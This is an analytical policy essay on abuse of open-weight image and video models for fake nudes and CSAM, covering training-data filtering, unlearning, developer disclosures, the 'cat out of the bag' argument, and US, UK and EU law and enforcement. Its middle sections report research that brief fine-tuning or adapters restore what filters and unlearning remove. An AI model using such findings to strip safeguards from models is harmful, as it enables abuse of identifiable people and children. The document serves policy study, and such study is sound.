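In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a service, watches what people try to do with it and fixes what it can before deciding whether to release the weights. The developer can also filter the training data, or train the finished model to refuse or fail at certain requests. The effects of these last two measures are stored in the weights, so every copy includes them. Their value after release depends on how long they last once someone tries to remove them.

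### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022, three months after the first version. Kamachee and colleagues later counted the sexually tagged derivative models of each generation on Civitai. They also give the ratio of sexual to non-sexual derivatives, so the number of non-sexual ones can be estimated.

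| Version | Adult content in the training data | Sexual derivatives | Ratio of sexual to non-sexual | Non-sexual derivatives (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 76,000 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 28,000 |

Version 2.x had about 200 times fewer sexual derivatives than 1.x, but that gap overstates the effect of filtering, because 2.x also had about 80 times fewer non-sexual derivatives. Most of the gap exists because hardly anyone built anything on 2.x. Relative to non-sexual derivatives, sexual ones were only about two and a half times rarer for 2.x than for 1.x.

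The filter may be one reason people avoided 2.x. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who thought others had abandoned 2.x because it couldn't make sexual images. Another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles, which has little to do with nudity. Version 2.x also had a different text encoder, the part that turns a written request into numbers, so requests that people had refined on 1.x could give different results. Users could avoid these problems by staying on 1.x, which was still free and already had adapters.

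SDXL adds less to the comparison than it seems to. Kamachee and colleagues think Stability AI resumed training on sexual content after the backlash, but the company's technical report on SDXL doesn't discuss such content. The main evidence that the data changed is the sexual use that the change is supposed to explain. Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it had filtered the datasets for later models to guard against CSAM, which leaves open how much adult pornography remained.

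The comparison shows that very few people retrained a filtered model for sexual content while an unfiltered one was available. It can't show that the filter reduced the number of abusive images, since anyone who wanted to make them could keep using 1.x, or what would have happened if the first version had also been filtered. People might have given up, or a few might have retrained it and shared the result. In addition, the tags cover all sexual content, including pictures of people who don't exist.

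### How filtering holds up against fine-tuning

Creţu and colleagues ran a controlled test of a different filter, which removes children from any training data that includes adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations recommend this so that the model can't combine the two. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, with "glasses" in place of the sexual content.

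The first difficulty is finding the images of children. The best of more than 20 automatic methods tested found 94 percent of them. In a dataset of 2 billion images, 7 percent of them showing children, it would miss about 8.4 million. It also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the images of people that included no children.

They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets, and asked people to judge the results. They measured how many attempts someone would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which

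1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With ordinary requests, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and 9 on the other. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little over 22 percent per image, so the filter was a minor obstacle at most. It did make the children in the pictures look older, about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 in the unfiltered models' pictures.

Brief fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the filter's remaining protection. One filtered model then needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no extra attempts. The filter also made no measurable difference to personalization.

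Even a perfect filter on the training data would not have solved this, because fine-tuning can add what the filter removed. The researchers simulated such a filter by choosing a Pokémon character that first appeared after their version of Stable Diffusion was trained. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried. After they fine-tuned it on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

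Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives "no protection to open-weight models". This seems right for a determined offender, but they measured how many attempts a person needs, not how many people give up. They also acknowledge that glasses, which stood in for sexual content in the experiment, may be a poor substitute because sexual content is more complex. Their filter removed children, whereas Stability AI's removed adult content, so the experiment doesn't directly contradict the experience with Stable Diffusion 2.x. Together, the experiment and that experience suggest that retraining a filtered model is easy, but that few people do it while they have a convenient alternative.

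Developers can also try to suppress an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning. Kamachee and colleagues' review finds most unlearning methods brittle, since unusual requests or a little fine-tuning can partly restore what the developer removed. It describes one newer method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images and still let users teach the model harmless subjects. A step is one round of adjustments to the model's weights, and Creţu and colleagues' experiments suggest that 2,500 steps can take only minutes on a data-centre processor. The method is an improvement, but someone willing to train for longer may still get past it.

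### What later developers did and disclosed

Alibaba devotes one sentence of its report on the video model Wan to sexual content, saying that it scored all its training data for such content and filtered it. Wan still became one of the open models that people use most for sexual video. The filter may have been too lenient, or users may have restored what it removed. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no answer.

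Besides testing, their review of ten open video models covered other safeguards. Only one of the developers answered their questions.

| Measure | Developers of the ten models that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 (Wan in one sentence, CogVideoX by email) |
| Unlearning or protection against fine-tuning | 0 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 (Cosmos, and CogVideoX by email) |
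| Staged release | 0 |
| A ban on NCII in the licence | 5 |

The most common safeguard was a licence restriction, which takes almost no effort to add and is the hardest to enforce. Two sections of Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, yet the model had the largest share of results in the sexual forums that Kamachee and colleagues searched. Developers may have done more than the researchers found, since some measures may have gone unreported and the researchers read only documents in English. But outsiders can't learn which safeguards work if developers don't describe them.

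Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, has disclosed much more. It filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM from the training data for its FLUX.2 models, then fine-tuned them several times to suppress abusive requests. It paid an outside firm, Cinder, to test its models and several competitors' with about 3,800 requests for NCII or CSAM, some of them disguised. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that the five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities, meaning requests that succeeded, as other popular open models, and that fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions.

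These figures come from a test the company commissioned, and it published how the models compare with each other but not their absolute failure rates. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the test also left out fine-tuning and adapters. That is a serious omission for this family, because models of real people made up a large share of the earlier Flux models' variants. The company expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning harder, which is plausible, but Creţu and colleagues' results are a reason to test this.

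The figures are still good evidence that a developer can make an unmodified open model much less likely to produce this material. The company says FLUX.2 also remained among the most capable open image models. If so, what happened to Stable Diffusion 2.x was not inevitable.

### The "cat out of the bag" argument

The obvious defence for developers who skip such safeguards is that one company's care is pointless because abusers can use another company's model. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It has four premises.

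1. Capable models without effective safeguards are already public, and nobody can recall them. This is true of image models and, since Wan, of video models as well.
2. Anyone who wants to abuse these models can find and use them. This is true of experienced hobbyists. It is less true of a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate and has never installed an image model, and Kamachee and colleagues stress that many perpetrators are minors with little skill. But that teenager can use a nudification website, and only the site's operator needs to know how the model works.
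3. The old models are good enough that safeguards on a new one would change nothing. This depends on what the new model can do. It is nearly true of an image model with no new abilities, but it was false of the first good open video models.
4. The safeguards would cost more than they are worth. Stable Diffusion 2.x lost its users, perhaps partly because of its filter, but FLUX.2 suggests that the cost can be small.

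The third premise is also much weaker for developers as a group than for any one developer, as the example of 18 developers in the section on marginal risk showed. Each developer who accepts the argument publishes another unprotected model, which the next developer can cite.

Kamachee and colleagues mainly answer the second premise. They argue that friction, meaning anything that makes abuse slower or harder, reduces harm even when people can get around it. Their best evidence comes from online piracy, where a 2023 analysis by Smith concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although determined users could still find free copies.

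The comparison is fair in that pirated films, like unprotected models, were already out and impossible to recall, and a small obstacle still changed what casual users did. But the obstacle was in search results, so the finding is better evidence of what hubs and search engines could achieve than of what filtering training data could.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over either. The 11 to 14 percent is an increase in purchases and doesn't measure how much piracy fell. People who gave up looking for a pirated film could buy the same film legally, but there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate. Without a legal alternative, some people who meet an obstacle may drop the idea, and others may try harder. One person who gets past the obstacle can also make images for a whole forum, or retrain the model and upload it for others.

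How much a developer's built-in filter hinders misuse depends on whether the hubs host derivatives that undo it. Once one person has retrained the model to undo the filter, thousands of others can download the result if a hub hosts it. If the big hubs remove such derivatives, each new user has to search for one elsewhere or do the retraining, and many of the less committed will probably not bother.

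## Many separate victims and a slow response

Face-swapped nudes first appeared on Reddit in December 2017, and the EU ban on software that makes such images took effect nine years later, on 2 December 2026. One explanation for the delay is that the harm was spread across many separate people, mostly women and girls, and that institutions respond less to scattered harm than to one large event, even when the total harm is similar.

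### The argument and its source

The argument assumes that each victim suffers a lot but usually alone, and that victims avoid publicity because a public complaint leads more people to look for the images. It also assumes that the companies on the other side are few enough to organise easily.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965. Suppose a new law would be worth V in total to a group, and one member would receive a fraction F of that. If campaigning for the law costs C, that member will pay for the campaign alone only if

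F × V > C

Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to 10,000 victims, or $10,000 each, and would cost five companies $50 million, or $10 million each. If a campaign costs $1 million, any one company would gain by paying for it alone, but no single victim would. The victims could split the cost at $100 each, but each would benefit from the law whether or not they paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

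Olson's theory only partly fits fake nudes. In his large groups, each member typically has little at stake, while a victim of this abuse may have a great deal. Victims more often fail to organize because they don't know of each other, or because speaking out would repeat the injury. And because many of the people a law would protect aren't victims yet, they don't campaign for it. Olson's theory also doesn't explain why one large event should matter more. To explain that, the argument must add that a sudden, visible event gives politicians and journalists a reason to act on something they had neglected.

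Some evidence supports the premises about victims. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the domains of 12 websites that sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that Bragg credited the seizure to a single woman's complaint. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, adds that prosecutors had spoken to victims who did not know anything could be done.

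The premise about organised companies is weaker, at least for platforms. Meta, Google and Snap publicly supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main American law on this abuse, and it passed the House by 409 to 2. The best-known objections came from civil-liberties groups. But the Act placed no duties on model developers, so its reception doesn't show how those developers would have reacted to a law that did.

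### The timeline

| Date | Event or rule | Whom the rule binds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Reddit users share face-swapped nudes of celebrities | |
| July 2019 | Virginia extends its law on intimate images to fakes | people who share them, in one US state |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion | |
| January 2024 | Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X | |
| January 2024 | UK offence of sharing intimate images, including fakes, takes effect | people who share them |
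| May 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal part | people who publish them or threaten to |
| February 2026 | UK offence of creating an intimate fake of an adult takes effect | people who make them or ask for them |
| 2026 | UK Crime and Policing Act creates an offence for models made for CSAM | people who make, adapt, possess or supply such models |
| May 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, platform duties | websites and apps that host users' content |
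| December 2026 | EU ban on nudification tools | suppliers of the tools, and professional users |

Lawmakers first targeted the people who share the images, and only later platforms and tools. The rules for tool makers mostly cover software built for abuse. Only the EU ban might also apply to the developer of a general image model.

The images of Swift show how fast a platform can act for one famous victim. X removed a post about 17 hours after it appeared, when it had about 45 million views, and within days X was blocking searches for her name. But Congress took another 16 months to pass a law, and the law's sponsors built their campaign largely around teenage girls who had agreed to speak publicly about fakes of themselves.

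Legislators responded faster to the flood of sexualised images from Grok. The EU had no ban on nudification tools during the first eight years of this kind of abuse, but signed one into law on 8 July 2026, a little over six months after the Grok episode began. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver 2026), members of the European Parliament started the push for a ban, and Grok drew more public attention than any of the small nudification sites.

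Grok's victims were as scattered as those of earlier abuse, so the number and isolation of victims can't fully explain the slow response to that abuse. The earlier abuse also had no single company to blame and no single place where everybody could see the pictures. Swift's case was similar to Grok's, and 404 Media traced some of the images of her to a group that used Microsoft's image generator, another closed service. Abuse with open models happens on thousands of home computers and small websites, and it has apparently never produced a comparable event. It may therefore get less political attention than abuse of closed services, even where it does as much harm.

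Some of the lawmakers behind the ban were affected by the problem themselves. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and reported that one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. Only eight members, all women, had fake sexual images of themselves online at the time, about 3 percent of the women. The sites had also put 22 members' profiles next to a link to a nudification tool, and other members appeared only in leftover search results. Even so, people who can propose legislation are far better placed to respond than most victims.

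### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires

The Act has two parts. The criminal part took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025. It bans publishing real or fake intimate images of people without their consent, so someone who makes a fake without publishing it has not broken this law.

The other part applies to platforms, which had a year to prepare. Since 19 May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't act (FTC, 2026). It also immediately sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms, the National Law Review reports.

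The platform duties apply to services where users can post. They probably don't cover a nudification website that sends the picture only to its customer, and they don't cover a company that publishes model weights. The Act also depends on the victim finding the image and asking for its removal. It can limit how far a fake spreads, but it doesn't make new fakes harder to produce.

### What the EU ban covers

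The EU ban is broader because it applies to the tools. Its text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that produce CSAM, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A supplier breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose. A supplier of a general system can break it too, if all of these conditions hold:

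1. The system's design, training, abilities or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable result.
2. Users can reproduce that result.
3. They can do so without significant technical modification.
4. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the result reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which sets out the official reasoning, lists safeguards that can qualify, including cleaned training data, refusal training and output filters. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer of open weights could build the first two into the model, but most of the video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed reported neither.

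How much this part of the ban affects the developer of a base model depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Retraining a filtered model for weeks presumably would. Loading someone else's adapter is less clear, because it takes only a download and a few clicks but changes what the model can do. If regulators treat that as significant, the developer faces little risk under this part of the ban. Otherwise, it may have to plan for adapters that other people will make after the release.

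It is also unclear when the ban applies to weights alone. The ban covers AI systems, and the AI Act defines a system as a model together with the other parts needed to use it. A web page where a model edits photographs that visitors upload is a system, but a file of weights may not be. Developers can't rely on the Act's usual exemption for open-source systems, because it excludes systems that fall under the bans, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

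Köver explains that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers against making open developers liable for every possible misuse by others, because it thought this would hurt research and favour the largest companies. Shultz and colleagues want regulators to go further and apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to sites that link to nudification tools.

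Two gaps in the EU ban on nudification apps matter for victims. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose, but the AI Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore probably outside the ban, which leaves the case to national criminal law. The ban also excludes pictures that show neither intimate parts nor a sexual act, so many of the bikini pictures that made Grok notorious would be legal under it.

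### Other explanations for the delay

Free-speech law has shaped the American rules. According to TechSpot, the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing a fake of an adult only if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm. Constitutional limits explain this narrow wording better than they explain the delay, because Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment and still did not make creating a fake of an adult an offence until 2026.

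Section 230, a 1996 law, also protects American platforms from most civil suits and state prosecutions over what users post, so state laws on intimate images put little pressure on them. This explains well why platforms had no federal duty to remove such images until 2026, but it explains less of the European record. European hosts lose their protection if they ignore a valid notice, but Shultz and colleagues point out that EU law still sets no fixed deadline for removal, unlike the 48 hours in the United States and now the United Kingdom.

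Many offenders are abroad or anonymous, which makes them hard to arrest. Many of the websites that Shultz and colleagues examined used domains that were registered or hosted outside the EU. The sites were also small, and the EU's strictest platform rules apply only to very large platforms and search engines. American authorities learned of one large deepfake site from Italian police, TechSpot reports. Closing a website doesn't always require an arrest, however. Bragg's office seized the 12 domains by court order without charging anybody.

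The EU text shows that it is also hard to define which tools to ban. A ban on any system that could make a fake nude would cover most image generators, while a ban on systems sold for that purpose would miss Grok. But a narrow ban on apps like DeepNude, which appeared in 2019 and did nothing but make fake nudes of women, would have needed only a sentence or two.

These explanations account for much of the form the laws took and some of the delay, but not for why even the simplest measures came so late. The low priority given to scattered victims remains a plausible reason for that. The comparison with CSAM is a better test of this explanation.

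### Why the law was quicker for children

Children depicted in CSAM are as scattered as adult victims and even less able to organise, but the law was not as slow to respond to them. Scattering alone therefore does not explain the delay for adults.

Britain could respond sooner to child sexual abuse material made with image models than to fake intimate images of adults, because it already had a law and a hotline for the former. It had extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to realistic fakes in 1994, 28 years before Stable Diffusion. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) dates from 1996, and NCMEC, which runs the American hotline, from 1984. When people began making this material with image models, British police could use existing law and the IWF could start counting the images within a year. For adults, Britain made sharing a fake intimate image an offence 17 months after Stable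 Diffusion's release, and creating one an offence about two years after that.

The same difference appears within one company. Civitai blocked models built for CSAM on its own initiative but allowed models of real adults until payment companies pressured it. Technical difficulty can't explain the difference, since an adapter of an actress is no harder to find than one made for CSAM.

The children's cases were easier to act on because consent is never in question, few people defend the material in public, and much of it records a violent crime. Children also had professional advocates such as NCMEC, which has staff, money and a legal role and can act without 10,000 families first having to find each other. This is consistent with Olson's theory, because a group that already has an organisation has overcome most of the difficulty of acting together. NCMEC exists partly because of a single event,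 the 1981 abduction and murder of six-year-old Adam Walsh, which shocked the United States. His parents helped to found the organisation.

The argument that scattered victims get a slow response therefore applies when nobody has the job of acting for them and their treatment is still in dispute. Even for children, the law was slow to cover tools. Britain's offence covering models made for CSAM came only in 2026, years after offenders had started building such models.

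### Laws that count only catastrophes

Some of the newest AI laws define the risks they cover in a way that excludes this abuse. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve one of the dangers the law lists: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

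Fake nudes fail nearly every part of that definition. The harm comes from thousands of incidents, each with one or two victims, and rarely involves death, physical injury or property damage. Even if a court counted psychological trauma as serious injury and treated all of Grok's images as one incident, they still wouldn't qualify, because making sexual images is not among the listed dangers.

Most image models are also too small for the law to cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Stable Diffusion's first version used about 150,000 hours on chips that can perform at most around 312 trillion operations a second:

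150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

That is about 600 times below the threshold, and the true figure was lower because chips never run at full speed throughout.

Two weeks later, Newsom signed another law for these victims, AB 621, which lets people sue those who knowingly help distribute sexual deepfakes of them. A legislature can reasonably deal with rare disasters and common abuse in separate laws, since the useful precautions differ. But problems arise if a developer or regulator judges whether a release is safe only by the catastrophe threshold. A model that helped people abuse 100,000 women, one at a time, would pass that test because none of the abuse would count toward the threshold.

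### Enforcement in 2026

American authorities have mostly gone after websites. In June the Justice Department used the TAKE IT DOWN Act to seize two domains, including that of the large deepfake site CFAKE (Quesada, *DOJ Seizes Domains Generating Nonconsensual Nude Deepfakes*, 2026). In September the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized the domains of 12 websites, which it called the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). It relied on a state law that makes the offence a misdemeanour, punishable by up to one year in jail. District Attorney Bragg acknowledged that many more sites were still running.

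Those 12 sites sold finished videos, mostly of public figures. Closing them does little to protect a private woman whose colleague has her photograph and a nudification app. San Francisco's city attorney has sued makers of such tools, and one company agreed in June 2025 to stay out of the business and pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025).

A site can also remain in search results after it is taken down. Nearly four months after the CFAKE seizure, Shultz and colleagues still found Google results from that domain for ten members of the European Parliament. The links no longer led to the content, but searches for those politicians still showed their names next to the site's. No one seems to have measured whether the 2026 seizures reduced the number of new fakes. The study of three deepfake forums in 2025 is not encouraging, since activity there did not fall after a large competitor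 closed.

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers was only days old in early December. On its first morning, Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most-visited nudification sites and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy (*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The tenth, which is subject to Estonian law, appeared to be offline (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). Together, the sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

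A site can stay online legally if it reliably prevents non-consensual images, so Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested the sites' safeguards. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None of the ten sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming consent.

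An unavoidable weakness of the test is that the ban protects identifiable people, and a site could in theory respond differently to a photograph of one. A site with only a tick-box probably could not tell the difference, but a regulator would need proof. Mantzarlis and Shultz therefore suggest a legal way to test the sites with photographs donated by real people. They also found that at least two of the sites sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. This is some of the first direct evidence that popular nudification services use open models, though it covers only a few sites and relies on the sites' own labels.

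Enforcement is mainly up to national regulators. Köver reports that Germany's regulator has received more than 40 new posts for all its work under the AI Act. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, less than the San Francisco company paid.

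The European Commission has instead started with the large companies through which people find these tools. On the first day of the ban, it asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to limit the spread of nudification apps. These companies have European offices, a lot to lose and some control over how many people reach the small sites. The October traffic figures give a baseline for judging whether this works. If EU visits to those sites fall much faster than visits from elsewhere, and don't reappear at new addresses, the ban is probably part of the reason.

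## How supporters and critics of open weights use the record

Supporters and critics of open weights both cite the image models of 2022, and they mostly agree about what happened. Stella Biderman of the open-model research group EleutherAI co-wrote both the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which stresses the benefits of openness, and the paper by Kamachee and colleagues, which documents the abuse. Kamachee and colleagues write that the abuse does not make open-weight models harmful on balance. Supporters and critics disagree about what the record implies for later releases, and their inferences often depend on unstated premises.

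### Supporters: thin evidence and better targets

In late 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accepted that people had used open models to make vast amounts of NCII and CSAM, but called the evidence for biological and cyber risks overstated. They wrote this in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post on the blog AI Snake Oil.

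Kapoor and colleagues developed the point a few months later. They found the risk analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed. The exception was a study by researchers at Stanford and Thorn on AI-generated CSAM. Kapoor and colleagues also discussed a 2023 report in which Elizabeth Seger and others warned that open models could help with three things that already happened without them: disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure.

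This was a fair description of the research at the time. But missing evidence would suggest that the other risks are low only if misuse of text left as many traces as misuse of images, and it leaves far fewer. Kapoor and colleagues don't conclude that those risks are low. They write that an incomplete study may still be right but isn't enough on its own to show an increased risk.

The AI Snake Oil post also argues that society should fight the harm downstream of the model. Its example is Civitai's bounties, which it describes as rewards for non-consensual pornography of real people. It calls sites like Civitai "choke points" and says action against them would work better than action against base models. This argument assumes that much of the abuse passes through sites that can be pressured, and that pressure reduces the abuse instead of moving it elsewhere.

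The record supports this only in part. Few of the bounties for likenesses of real people were openly sexual. Civitai banned models under pressure from payment companies, but users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face.

People who make CSAM depend less on hubs because they can share adapters privately. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025, including likenesses of identified abuse victims and child actors. Action at hubs and apps probably does little to stop these offenders.

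In a 2024 *Teen Vogue* article quoted by Transformer, Hugging Face executives called for an end to sexual deepfakes and wrote that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". That is reasonable if everyone involved does their part, but a year later the company was still hosting models that broke its own rules.

### Supporters: benefits and the failures of closed services

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* quotes several organisations that argued for the benefits of open weights in comments to the agency. Stability AI argued that open models spread the economic gains to small businesses as well as large technology companies. EleutherAI wrote that open models let many more researchers work on safety. The software company Databricks thought the biggest risks would come from prohibiting open weights.

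One can go further and claim that society gained a popular tool from Stable Diffusion while institutions coped with the abuse. Some figures support this. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* reported that in June 2023, realistic AI images made up less than 1 percent of the CSAM files shared in a sample of offender communities. A later update still put the share at around 1 percent. AI material had not swamped the rest, as some people had feared it would.

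Even 1 percent of a very large number of files can involve many children, and no comparable figure exists for fake nudes of adults. Between Thorn's two analyses, the share of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66 percent to 82.8 percent, which makes them harder to recognise and count.

The claim also depends on the moral premise that benefits to users can make up for injuries to other people, most of whom never chose to have anything to do with these models. We accept this premise for many technologies, but usually with safety rules and a way for injured people to get compensation.

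Supporters of open weights are right that closed services also fail to prevent harm, so keeping weights private is not enough. NTIA cites the Taylor Swift images and the Biden call, and Grok is a much larger example. These cases are a reason to release a particular model only if its developer would otherwise run a similarly careless service.

Even a careless service may deter some offenders. IWF analysts saw people on dark-web forums advising each other not to make CSAM with cloud services such as Grok's image generator, because the company might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned users who tried. Other people did use Grok to make sexual images of children, so the deterrent was far from complete. Someone running a model at home faces no such deterrent, which is one reason the IWF gives for calling open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice". The IWF gives no percentage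 to support that description and acknowledges that it cannot see much of the activity.

### Critics: failed filters and slow responses to warnings

Critics often begin with how quickly Stable Diffusion's safeguards failed. Kamachee and colleagues write that its licence, beta testing and filter offered no substantial barrier to misuse, and nothing in the record contradicts them. But these safeguards were weak, so their failure doesn't show that every safeguard on an open model will fail as easily.

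Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers could have made the abuse harder, and that those who release capable models without trying to do so foreseeably contribute to it. Thorn is more pessimistic about what a developer can achieve alone. It thinks that following best practices for cleaning Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who retrained the model had also followed them. Thorn still calls such measures crucial.

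Its evidence is that the most popular tools for making CSAM in dark-web communities were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that someone had trained further on adult pornography. These offenders were evidently willing to use retrained models. But the original model's training data already included sexual images, so this doesn't show how many people would have retrained a model trained without them.

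Critics also complain that companies ignored warnings until there were victims, and sometimes long afterwards. Thorn and Stanford researchers reported in June 2023 that offenders were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make CSAM. The model stayed on Hugging Face until David Evan Harris and David Willner, who wrote about it in IEEE Spectrum, began contacting the companies involved. Harris announced its removal in September 2024, 15 months after the researchers' report.

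Some organizations had taken the problem seriously. Stability AI had filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, and LAION withdrew its dataset once it learned of the CSAM. Ten companies, including Stability AI, Civitai and Meta, committed to Thorn's principles for preventing AI-generated CSAM. Civitai also co-wrote the paper behind those principles. Thorn cites that paper as evidence of a consensus that hosts should at least temporarily withdraw models capable of producing CSAM, but Civitai went on offering Stable Diffusion 1.5.

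Critics who cite this history as a reason to heed the next warning assume that warnings about open models usually come true. NTIA describes one that may not have come true. Campaigners in India's 2024 election used open models to make synthetic videos of politicians, and observers worried that voters could not tell them from real ones. According to some accounts written after the election, this did not become a serious problem, and the technology helped politicians reach voters in more languages. Judging how reliable such warnings are requires counting the ones that proved wrong as well as the ones that came true.

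### Critics: no recall, and the next models

Few people dispute that Stable Diffusion was impossible to withdraw once released, and NTIA accepts that the same is true of open weights in general. Permanence makes a harmful release worse, but it isn't evidence that a release is harmful. It also preserves the benefits, such as researchers' access to old models.

Critics still see a point in removal. Thorn wants hosting sites to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5, its derivatives and any other model trained on CSAM until someone rebuilds them without it. So Thorn, like the supporters who talk of choke points, relies on those sites to limit the damage.

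The critics' main prediction is that stronger open models will repeat the pattern. Kamachee and colleagues see this happening with video. The IWF cites expert estimates that open models trail commercial ones by several months and that the gap is narrowing. It expects offenders to gain abilities that first appear in closed models.

The figures for video are consistent with this. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, when its count of abuse videos rose sharply. It also cautions that the count depends on where analysts look. The prediction holds for another model only if the model offers something abusers want and its developer takes as few precautions. Black Forest Labs' work on FLUX.2 suggests developers don't have to repeat the choices made in 2022.

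### The IWF's call for binding rules

The IWF makes the most demanding policy proposals. In January 2026, its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* called for a statutory duty of care that would require generative AI services to build child safety into their products. In March, the IWF asked the UK government to make companies evaluate and safeguard models before release, citing a poll in which 82 percent of British adults wanted regulation to ensure that AI is safe by design. The poll question was too broad to show much about what people think of open weights. In the EU, the IWF wants binding obligations to back up the voluntary codes, and it wants regulators to treat AI-generated CSAM as a systemic risk under the AI Act.

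How much this would affect open models depends on the test. The IWF's proposal for a British AI law would require companies to ensure before release that their systems "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". A closed service could nearly meet that standard by refusing to let customers fine-tune its model on such material. An open image model that can draw people probably could not meet it, because Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed.

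Taken literally, then, the proposal would ban most open image models, although the IWF doesn't ask for a ban and accepts that open-source technology supports legitimate research. This is close to what the AI Snake Oil post feared when it argued that making developers liable for downstream harms would amount to a ban on open models. A rule that left room for them would have to specify how much retraining a model must withstand. (The IWF has also offered to act as an independent tester, so it has an institutional interest in mandatory testing as well as unusual expertise.)

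### How NTIA used the record

In its July 2024 report, written after 332 public comments, NTIA agreed with the critics about sexual images. It found that open models had increased the marginal risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both closed models and older technology, because people could make so much material so quickly. It expected the threat to grow as the models improved, but recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them for now.

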